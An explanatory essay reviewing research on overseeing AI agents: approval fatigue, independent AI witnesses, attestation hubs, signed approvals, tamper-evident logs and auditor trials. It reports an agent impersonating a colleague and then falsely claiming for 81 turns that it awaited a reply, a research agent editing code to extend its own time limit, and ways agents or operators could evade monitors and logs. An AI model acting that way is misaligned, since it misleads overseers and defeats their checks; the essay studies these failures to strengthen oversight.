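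A witness is most useful when the agent doesn't know it should ask. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The error typically began about a fifth of the way through, so an approval request at the end would have come late. Having independent judges read the unused evidence was one of the remedies that could have addressed most of the failures. But an AI model made these assessments, and nobody tested the remedies. The sample also had no successful runs, so it can't show how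 many false alarms such judges would raise.

Even an agent that knows about a danger may have no reason to ask. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds private knowledge to the Oversight Game. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf's bracket is giving way. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. She values a safe grab at 430 and a hazardous one at −840, so on average she expects to gain:

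0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it whenever it asked.

Tong doesn't include a witness, but we can use the same numbers to work out how accurate one would need to be. The operator would step in if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. A witness's flag would raise her estimate from 30% to 34% if the witness were only about 1.2 times as likely to flag a broken bracket as a sound one. For comparison, the payment witness is 16 times as likely to flag a faulty payment as a sound one. A fairly poor witness could therefore prevent the accident, as long as it had some evidence about the bracket and could report directly to the operator without waiting for the robot to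 ask.

If an agent asks about everything, the operator learns nothing from its requests about whether there is a hazard, so her estimate of the chance of one stays at 30%.

### What people catch

The models mostly assume that a human who looks will see the fault. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

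In the first study, people ran several errands at once and could watch the agent, edit its plan or take over. Adding a pizza to an online cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, while working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in ten of twelve. Six times, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

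In the third study, each person judged eight finished tasks, half of which had wrong answers. For four tasks they had the agent's ordinary log of steps and screenshots. For the other four they had a new display, which also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence.

| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
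| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display but didn't find more of them. The small rise in accuracy, which could easily be chance, came entirely from two fewer false alarms. (These counts are derived from the percentages and averages in the paper.) People who accepted a wrong answer became more confident in it.

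One likely reason is that the new display still relied on the agent's account. The researchers wrote the list of requirements by hand but followed the agent's log, so the display showed a green check mark beside any requirement that the log wrongly recorded as complete.

The people in this study knew that their only job was to judge the answers. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, studied a scientist who also had other work to do. The scientist and a team of AI agents spent more than 50 hours mapping films of tiny crystals with an X-ray beam. A lead agent passed the scientist's instructions to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose the next measurement and drew the results. Afterwards, an AI system reviewed all the messages to identify who first caught each error.

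| Experiment | Errors someone caught | By the scientist | By the lead agent | By specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87 | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| Second | 162 | 9% | 41% | 51% |
| Third | 143 | 18% | 48% | 34% |

These are shares of the errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many errors everyone missed. The agents' figures also include mistakes they made and caught themselves, which account for between a quarter and two fifths of all cases. The study had one scientist and no comparison team, so it can't show how many errors would have remained without the human.

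It does show that the scientist caught a different kind of error. In the third experiment, the scientist set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid, because the program was ignoring the setting. A specialist agent then fixed the problem. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, whereas the scientist looked at whether the results made physical sense. An officer might likewise notice that a small workshop has ordered enough valves for a refinery, even though every document matches.

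### Help from the agent and help from a witness

An AI can help people review work, but it matters whether the same AI did the work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested help from the model under review. They chose the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which could be chance. The help mostly led people to agree with the model when it was right, and it is less clear that it helped them catch the model's errors, which is an approver's job.

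People could add little, because the model was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the full set of questions. The model's confidence was similar for its right and wrong answers, so confidence scores couldn't identify those questions. Using the scores to choose which questions to send to people raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure about. This helped with reading long stories and searching for facts but not with spotting deception, perhaps because the smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation rather than whether someone in it was lying. An agent that decides which parts of its work a human should check can leave out an important part.

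The default-judgment study tested something closer to an independent witness. An AI assistant checked a case prepared by the debt collector, comparing the collector's claims with the attached evidence. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and highlighted the supporting passages in the original files. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%.

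| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections. Summed over all requirements, the detailed results imply that these fell by about half with the assistant, from roughly 145 to 75, while the number of defects caught rose from 67 to 75 out of 89. Students with the assistant did only slightly better than the assistant alone. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided. Court staff with four minutes per case might rely on the assistant more than students with ten.

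*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested what people do when the witness is wrong. Three AI agents scored teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos by themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of these errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

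The AI also caught mistakes that the experts had missed. One biology video put DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's unaltered scores, but no comparison group rated the videos twice without seeing those scores, so practice may explain some of the gain.

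In both of these studies, the AI checked work by people or companies. Apart from the debate experiments, none of the studies here randomly assigned people to approve an AI agent's work with or without a report from an independent witness. The X-ray agents caught each other's errors, but they all ran on the same model and worked on the same task. The evidence for giving an approver an independent witness therefore comes mostly from related tasks.

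### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that today's agents encourage it. The user has to keep track of the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee its consequences, while trying to get their own work done. People then take shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In the X-ray experiments, the agent running the instrument asked permission even for trivial actions, such as slightly changing a sample's name.

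Fatigue can get worse over time. In 1983, Bainbridge pointed out that as machines take over more of the work, operators lose the skills they need to step in, which she called an "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues expect the same with AI agents and warn that careless approvals may also be used in training. If a developer treats every approval as a sign of good work, an officer who approves the payment for 400 valves without checking it teaches the agent that the payment was correct.

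In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that an approver must know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before the damage is done. They describe a scientific research agent whose experiments ran past a time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An approver who saw only the finished result would have had no reason to object.

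They also point out that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Reliability also makes approval records harder to interpret. If 1% of a coding agent's requests would do harm, a user who reads carefully and refuses all of those accepts 99% of requests, while a user who reads nothing accepts 100%. A high acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove that approval has become a formality. Planting a few harmless but clearly wrong requests would tell the two users apart.

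Some coding products now let a separate model review the agent's actions in the user's place and interrupt the user only when it objects. Suppose such a reviewer has the payment witness's error rates, and 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful. It would stop eight of the harmful actions and about 50 sound ones. The user would get about 58 requests instead of 1,000, but about six in seven would be false alarms, so fatigue could return. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave about 13 requests, most of them about real problems.

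The two harmful actions that the reviewer misses go ahead without anyone seeing them. Whether that's acceptable depends on what the user would have caught without the reviewer. A reviewer that misses a fifth of harmful actions is worse than a user who reads all 1,000 requests carefully, but better than one who stops reading after the first fifty.

### Asking only about decisions that matter

Asking for approval less often can reduce fatigue, and many agents already let users require permission for certain kinds of action, such as deleting a file. But such rules can miss some of the most consequential decisions, which look routine. For example, an agent that tests another AI system might edit one line of code to accept answers with roughly the right meaning when the user had asked for exact matches, which would change what the scores measure.

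In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI witnesses can pick out such decisions. One of their three tests used records of real programming sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The witness saw the record only up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user should have checked. The best of eight models scored 0.52 out of 1. Sun and colleagues also built a program that groups the record into what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied, with links to the original text. This raised most models' scores, but the witnesses still often failed to identify what the user cared about.

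A shorter list of requests also has to make people more careful if it is to catch more faults. Suppose the officer catches 54% of faulty payments, the same share as the people judging Magentic-UI's answers. Reviewing all 10,000 payments would let 460 faults through. Reviewing only the 1,250 flagged payments at the same catch rate would let 568 through, because the witness misses 200 of the 1,000 faults and the officer misses 368 of the other 800. To let fewer than 460 through, the officer would have to catch more than about two thirds of the faults on the shorter list. That seems achievable with an eighth of the work, and few people would keep up a 54% catch rate over 10,000 payments. But a company should measure the officer's catch rate, because a shorter list can save a lot of time and still let more faults through.

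### Showing evidence instead of a narrative

Approvers also do better when they see evidence than when they read an account of what the agent did. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of the agent's work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked its claims to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries, but people's explanations support this finding. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

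For the valves, the officer should see the signed delivery record next to the invoice, not a description of how the agent matched them. The default-judgment assistant similarly showed quotations from the files, after a program confirmed that each one really appeared there. Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without quotations, so it is unclear how much the quotations contributed. Evidence can also create false confidence. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and some people in the Magentic-UI studies accepted wrong answers because they came with supporting screenshots.

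A display of evidence should therefore also show what is missing. Several people in the second study wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. The later display marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown. An officer would probably treat "no delivery record found" quite differently from "340 valves delivered".

### Judging before seeing the witness's verdict

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, a tendency known as anchoring. The remedy is to have the officer record a judgment before reading the witness's report. The experts in the teaching-video study worked this way, and they left 79% of their ratings unchanged when the AI's score was a planted error. But they also left 83% unchanged when the AI was right, so judging first may have made them less open to good advice as well as bad. Since every expert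 judged first, the study can't show whether seeing the AI's score earlier would have misled them more.

Judging first also takes longer, because the officer must finish the review before getting any help. A company could reserve it for large payments and a random sample of the rest. Even when the officer doesn't know who is right, disagreements with the witness would show where a second review by a colleague is most likely to find an error. Suppose the witness is wrong about 10% of the payments judged this way, and the officer disagrees with it as often as the experts did with the AI judge, which was 44% of the time when the judge was wrong and 10% when it was right. The officer and the witness would disagree on about 13% of these payments, and the witness would be wrong in about a third of those.

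## How can an action be cleared beforehand and proved afterwards?

After the finance officer approves a payment, the company still has to make sure the bank pays the approved amount to the approved account. A year later, an auditor may require proof of who approved the payment and on what evidence. If the AI agent holds the bank password and keeps the only log, the company can't be sure that the payment will match the approval or that the record is accurate.

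### Evidence first, then the payment

Human institutions often require evidence before a professional takes a serious action, but rarely supervise the professional's reasoning. In the United States, a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents. The agent plans freely but can't carry out certain actions itself. A separate service, the hub, releases them after it receives an attestation for each condition, which is a signed statement from one independent party that the condition holds.

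A payment for the valves, at $20 each, might go like this:

1. The agent tells the hub that it wants to pay the supplier $8,000 for 400 valves. The hub gives the request a random number and lists the attestations it needs.
2. The agent asks the warehouse system how many valves arrived, the supplier register which account belongs to the supplier, and the purchasing system whether the order is still unpaid. Each returns a signed answer that includes the request number and an expiry time.
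3. The agent passes the answers to the hub, which checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, and makes sure that no answer is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule, such as "pay if the amount equals the quantity received times the agreed price, the account matches and the order is unpaid". It refuses anything that the rule doesn't allow.

The warehouse answers 340, so the hub refuses. The agent can make a new request for $6,800, but it has to collect new attestations because the old ones carry the old request number. It can't forge them, since it doesn't have the signing keys. The hub must store the amount and the account with the request number. Otherwise the agent could collect evidence for one payment and submit another.

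The same evidence always leads to the same decision, so an auditor can rerun the rule later. In Salfeld-Nebgen's software example, the hub releases a new version of a program only if its tests passed and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers approved it, no review comments are still open and a security scan found no serious flaw. Each released action produces a signed receipt, which the rule for a later action can require. In the prescribing example, a transferred patient can't get the drug until there is a receipt for the release of their earlier medical records.

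The hub can confirm that the warehouse system signed the figure 340, but not that the clerk counted correctly. A true answer can also go out of date. If the agent requests two payments for the same delivery at the same moment, both requests can get a valid "unpaid" answer before either payment goes out. A short expiry time makes this less likely, but the hub should still check again just before it pays.

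The hub also governs only the actions the company has listed. An agent that can't pay a fraudster directly might first change the account number in the supplier register, if nobody listed that as a serious action. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent can also split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. The paper comes with working code but doesn't measure how many errors the design prevents.

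### Approval by one person or several

The hub's rule can also require a human's approval, which in practice is often a click in a chat tool. An outsider can't verify the click afterwards, and the service that asked for it may be able to fake it. *counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026) proposes a format for approvals that avoids both problems.

The agent signs a request that states the action, who may approve it, how many approvals it needs, the deadline, and the default outcome if nobody decides in time. Each approver signs their answer with their own key, which can stay on their phone or laptop. A coordinating service delivers the requests and records the answers. When an action needs more than one approver (a quorum), the service holds none of their keys, so it can't forge their approval. A separate register shows which key belongs to whom. The first version of the format lacked this protection,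 and a compromised service could have forged its receipts. For a single approver, the draft still lets the service vouch for the decision, so the company has to trust the service in that case.

In one of Kumaresan's examples, a payment to a supplier needs approval from the company's financial controller within ten minutes. The controller doesn't answer, so the payment is refused by default, and the service signs a receipt recording that the time ran out. An auditor can later use the receipt to tell the timeout apart from a deliberate refusal.

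Kumaresan argues that the worst a dishonest service can do is withhold or delay a request, so that the default answer applies. This is fairly harmless if the default is refusal. If the default were approval, the service could get a payment approved by never delivering the request, and an agent could do the same by sending it when the approvers are likely to be asleep. Because the agent writes the request, the company needs to check that the default, the deadline and the list of approvers match its own policy. The draft leaves that policy to others.

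Adding approvers doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Suppose each officer independently misses 46% of faulty payments, as the people judging Magentic-UI's answers did. If two officers must both approve, 21% of the faulty payments get through. If three officers vote and any two can approve a payment, 44% get through, which is hardly better than with a single officer. But if any one of the three can veto a payment, only about 10% get through. Allowing vetoes therefore matters more here than the number of officers, though a veto can also stop a sound payment. These figures don't hold if the second officer signs because the first one did. The signatures can't confirm that both officers read the delivery record, because they show only that someone used two different keys.

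The format is only a proposal, so a vendor that implements it has not met a standard. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that an author submits to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts last at most six months, and this one expires in January 2027. According to its own text, Internet-Drafts should be cited only as "work in progress".

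### When the law requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a kind of quorum for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a station's camera footage with a database. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

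The requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so this exception could remove much of the requirement's effect.

The rule also doesn't apply yet, although the AI Act has been in force since August 2024. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market or in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

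The article requires separate verification but doesn't say whether the second person may see the first person's conclusion. If so, the second person could anchor on that conclusion and simply repeat it.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

Signed approvals and attestations also serve as records that outsiders can check. The main tool for this is the hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one digit in the delivery record will almost certainly change its hash, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The company can therefore give an auditor the hash today and the record next year, and the auditor can confirm that nobody changed the record in between.

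The signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The warehouse's signature shows that someone with the warehouse's private key signed exactly this record.

A hash chain can protect the order of a log's entries by including in each entry the hash of the one before. If someone alters entry 12, its new hash no longer matches the one in entry 13. But whoever keeps the log can recompute all the later hashes and produce a consistent false log. An outsider can detect the forgery only if they have kept one of the original later hashes as a checkpoint. Kumaresan warns in a draft that a hash chain is only as strong as the checkpoint held by the person relying on it.

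A transparency log is a public log to which people can only add entries. It combines the entries' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. This structure is called a Merkle tree. In a log with a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular receipt is included, so nobody has to download the rest. Independent organizations co-sign the root, which keeps the log's operator from quietly replacing old entries, but they don't check whether the events recorded in the receipts happened.

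### A sealed log can still be false

These tools protect an entry only after someone has written it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the entry is false from the start. They added a hash chain to the log of Aider, a coding agent. They then made Aider's harness, the software that runs the model and writes the log, leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and, in another 14, add a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

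Logs can also lose content without tampering. When the model behind SWE-agent, another coding agent, requested several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs of 19 of 28 runs were incomplete, with no sign that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework's own software.

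Careful reading doesn't make up for this. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as altered 49% of the logs that the researchers had changed and 5% of those they hadn't. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

The successful approach used a second log that the harness couldn't write to. A separate program recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Another program then checked each log against the other. On 84 new runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, it reported 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms. It also found real gaps in 15 of the unaltered logs, all from SWE-agent.

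The second log has to cover events as well as messages. In another test, the researchers changed a failed software test to "passed" before the result reached either the model or the harness's log. The messages in the second log contained the same false result, but its record of processes included the test program's exit code, which exposed all 11 cases. If someone had falsified the valve delivery figure on its way to the agent, the auditor would need the warehouse's own copy, because a copy of what the agent read would contain the false figure.

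### Receipts from the services an agent uses

The company that runs the agent may also run the second log, and could then alter both logs. An outside party's record is harder for the company to alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their second log.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) extends this to every service that an agent uses. Its proposed system, Sello, has the service that receives an agent's call sign a receipt for it. To pay a supplier, for example, the agent gives the bank a token, a signed digital permit that includes the owner's public encryption key. The bank checks the token and makes or refuses the payment. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the instruction and the response. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs the encrypted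 version with its own key, and sends it to a transparency log that other organizations co-sign.

Later, the finance officer can search the log for the token's hash, check the bank's signature and the proof that the receipt is in the log, and decrypt the receipt. The agent can't change the receipt because it doesn't have the bank's key. It also can't make the bank encrypt the receipt to someone else, because that would break the signature on the token. If the instruction the bank received has a different amount from the one the officer approved, their hashes won't match.

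A receipt is less than half a kilobyte. On a laptop, a service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it, not counting the time to send the receipt to a public log. Computation is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

The more serious limits concern who takes part. If the agent does something that reaches no service, such as copying a customer list to its own disk, there is no receipt, so an empty log can mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted where nobody was recording. A service can also collude with whoever runs the agent and sign a false receipt, for the same rewards that tempt any witness. Receipts from several services make collusion harder, because a real delivery would probably also leave traces with the carrier and the warehouse, although a missing trace is only grounds for suspicion.

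Services also have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A bank that issues receipts takes on extra work and creates evidence that customers could use against it. A large customer might demand receipts in its contract, but a small company can't expect its bank to build a receipt system just for it.

Even if every service takes part, the log's operator could return only ten of the officer's twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. To guard against this, the officer could download the whole log, or services could send their receipts to several logs. The operator could also sign a statement that the log's answer is complete, but Sello doesn't yet include this.

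The officer also has to be clear about which event a receipt covers. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes separate records for a decision, the resulting instruction, its execution and its effect. For the valves, these would be the officer's approval, the order to the bank, the transfer, and the money in the supplier's account. A single log entry of "paid" could refer to any of them. The format includes hashes of both the authorized action and the executed action, so an auditor can compare them. Abak also points out that anyone with a valid key can sign a false report.

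### Does a person approve every email?

Companies also make claims about all of an agent's actions, and no single receipt can prove such a claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through the example "a person approves every external email" for an invented firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them.

To make the claim precise enough to check, Zhao first narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of the firm's policy requires a grant for each of these emails. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together. The narrower claim is weaker than the original, which also covered emails without attachments.

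The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the grants it issues, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the firm. An auditor uses these three records to check the claim that the agent sent only authorized emails. The records support the claim if the gateway's log is complete and every email in it from the agent matches a grant. They contradict the claim if they establish even one violation. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor reports which record is missing.

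| What the auditor has | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable, since settings don't show what the agent sent |
| First email: all three records agree, and the approval came first | This email followed the policy |
| Second email: a click in the agent's chat window, a delivery in the gateway's log, and no grant in the server's complete log | Violation, so the claim is contradicted |
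| Third email: no grant in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email is undecidable |
| Last email: in the gateway's log, but missing from the agent's signed log | This email is undecidable, since someone else may have used the agent's account |

Someone clicked to confirm the second email and may well have wanted to send it. But the agent's own software recorded the click, and the policy requires a grant from the server. The email therefore broke the policy, though this does not mean the user did anything wrong.

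The lost log may have contained the grant for the third email, so it would be a mistake to treat the missing grant as a violation. Losing the log is also a failure, which Zhao recommends reporting separately.

One violation contradicts the claim, however many other emails followed the policy. Suppose instead that the second email turned out to have a valid grant, the firm recovered the lost hour and found a grant there for the third email, and the gateway's records showed that an employee had sent the last one. The auditor would still have to match every other email from March to a grant and confirm that no email could bypass the gateway before calling the claim supported.

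The last row of the table shows the difference between integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries, and completeness means that every event has an entry. Zhao proves that a log's completeness can't be established from the log alone. Suppose that in one version of March the agent sends two emails, both with grants, and that in another it also sends a third without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both versions, including every hash and signature, but the claim is true in the first and false in the second. An auditor who reads only that log can't tell which version happened, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A checkpoint with an outsider doesn't help, because the outsider receives the same entries either way. The auditor can tell the versions apart by checking the gateway's log, which includes the third email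 if the agent sent it.

The proof assumes that the outside records are accurate and that the firm may omit actions but never invents them. It shows the minimum an auditor needs but doesn't show that this is enough, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on real records. The conclusion still matters to anyone buying a "tamper-proof" log, because such a log may not be complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao advises buyers to ask which record the agent does not write.

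For payments, the bank statement can serve as that record. The officer can match each payment on the statement to an approval, and each approval to a payment. A payment without an approval is a violation even if it doesn't appear in the agent's log. Bookkeepers already reconcile accounts this way every month, and the method works for an agent as long as the company includes every account the agent can draw on.

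### Questions about private records

Sometimes the record that would settle a claim belongs to a company that won't show it to outsiders. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that reads the record for the outsider. It runs in a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that can prove which program it is running and keeps even the computer's owner from interfering. The outsider asks questions, and the auditor can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A parts supplier could use this to confirm that its shipping file lists 340 valves for an order without revealing its other customers.

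With enough questions, an outsider could still extract a secret piece by piece. An answer with four possible values reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions per session caps the leak at 80 bits, too few to reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Four sessions could in theory reveal the whole key, so the limit should cover all sessions together.

Rowstron tested the system on the code behind 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as private. Whenever the outsider had the wrong paper, the system correctly reported that the code didn't match it. The system also answered three questions about the code alone, such as whether it looked complete. Of those 63 answers, 18 changed between the runs with the right and wrong papers, although the code was the same. Rowstron attributes this mostly to borderline cases, but a single one-word answer still isn't very reliable.

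The test only simulated the protected hardware. The auditor also sent material to an outside model, Gemini 3 Pro, so the data's owner had to trust Google too. The owner could hide instructions to the auditor in the files. The system can't prevent this, but it keeps signed evidence of which files the auditor read. The owner also chooses the files, so a supplier could remove an unfavorable shipping record before the audit begins.

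### What no record shows

Public documents about AI agents describe how actions are recorded much more often than how they are judged. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and other public documents. Of these, 37 clearly described activity logs, six the points where someone could stop the agent, and four independent checks. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge what the agent had done, and a log is of little use to someone, such as a supplier, who has nowhere to send a complaint. The systems may have controls that their documents don't mention.

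Even a complete set of records can't show that the approver understood what they approved. In Zhao's example, the gateway delivered the first email four seconds after the user approved the grant. The records prove that the approval came first, but not that the user had opened the attachment. A company could log how long each request stayed on the screen and whether the officer opened the delivery record. That could expose some careless approvals, such as 40 payments approved in two minutes. But if one payment stayed on the screen for ten minutes, the log couldn't show whether the officer was thinking carefully, had approval fatigue or was on the phone.

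The records also can't show that the action was wise. Suppose all 400 valves arrive, the account number is right and the controller approves the payment in time. The company may still have bought valves for a plant that it should have closed. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor whose prescription meets every formal requirement but serves an illegitimate purpose. The hub checks the conditions for the action that the agent declared, not whether the human wanted that action or whether the company wrote a sensible rule. The records can show a reviewer what the officer could have known at the time, but the reviewer still needs some knowledge of the business to judge whether buying the valves made sense.

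## What has been learned from outside auditors and second readers?

Hardly any field studies have followed an AI agent, a human principal and an independent witness working together. But researchers have measured the results of people checking each other's work in factories, breast-screening clinics and hospital wards.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution board. An auditor had to visit each plant three times a year and sample its air and water pollution. The plant corresponded to the agent, the board to the principal and the auditor to the witness, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

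Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements. The board thought the reports were unreliable and did little with them.

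Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a trial they ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers left 240 plants in the old system and randomly chose 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
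- A central fund paid every auditor about $900 per audit, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned $1,050, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

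Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some bias remained, since auditors still reported 39% of plants just under the particulate limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

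Several auditing firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits how the board used its powers. Closure warnings and orders to cut off power made up less than 10% of its responses when a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but more than 70% when a plant was above ten times the limit. Honest reports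 seem to have changed behavior mainly where the plant could expect the board to act on them.

### Which change made the difference?

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. But reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as accuracy began to affect pay, and nothing similar happened in the old system. Pay for accuracy probably helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

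The higher fee alone would probably not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had measured nothing before would have to spend about $520 more to do the work properly, but the average fee rose by only about $420. Without re-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money or shared it with the plant. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

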